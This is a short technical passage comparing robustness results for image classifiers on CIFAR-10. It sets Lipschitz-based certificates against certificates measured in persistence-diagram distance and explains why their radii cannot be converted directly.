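Even two results for ordinary classifiers on the same images can be hard to compare. Brau and colleagues put the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 74 percent, for an attack that may change every colour value by 8/255. That allows a Euclidean change of up to 1.74, about 12 times the 36/255 allowed for the 81.7 percent result. The 74 percent is also an upper bound on accuracy under attack, and the 81.7 percent is a lower bound.

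Certificates in diagram distance are even harder to compare with these. The Stable Rank Network's 51.3 percent is for point clouds. Its radius limits how far a diagram can move, while LipNeXt's limits the length of a change to an image. No fixed factor converts one radius into the other, because two very different images can have the same diagram.

For a classifier that reads the sublevel-set diagrams of greyscale versions of the images, a certificate of 36/255 in bottleneck distance would hold for every change to the image with Euclidean length up to 36/255. It would guarantee far more than LipNeXt does at the same radius, because it would also cover changing all the colour values by up to 36/255 at once, and the Euclidean length of that change can be 55 times as large. But it is harder to obtain. A fair comparison would run both classifiers on the same test images and report certified accuracy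 for the same changes to the pixels.
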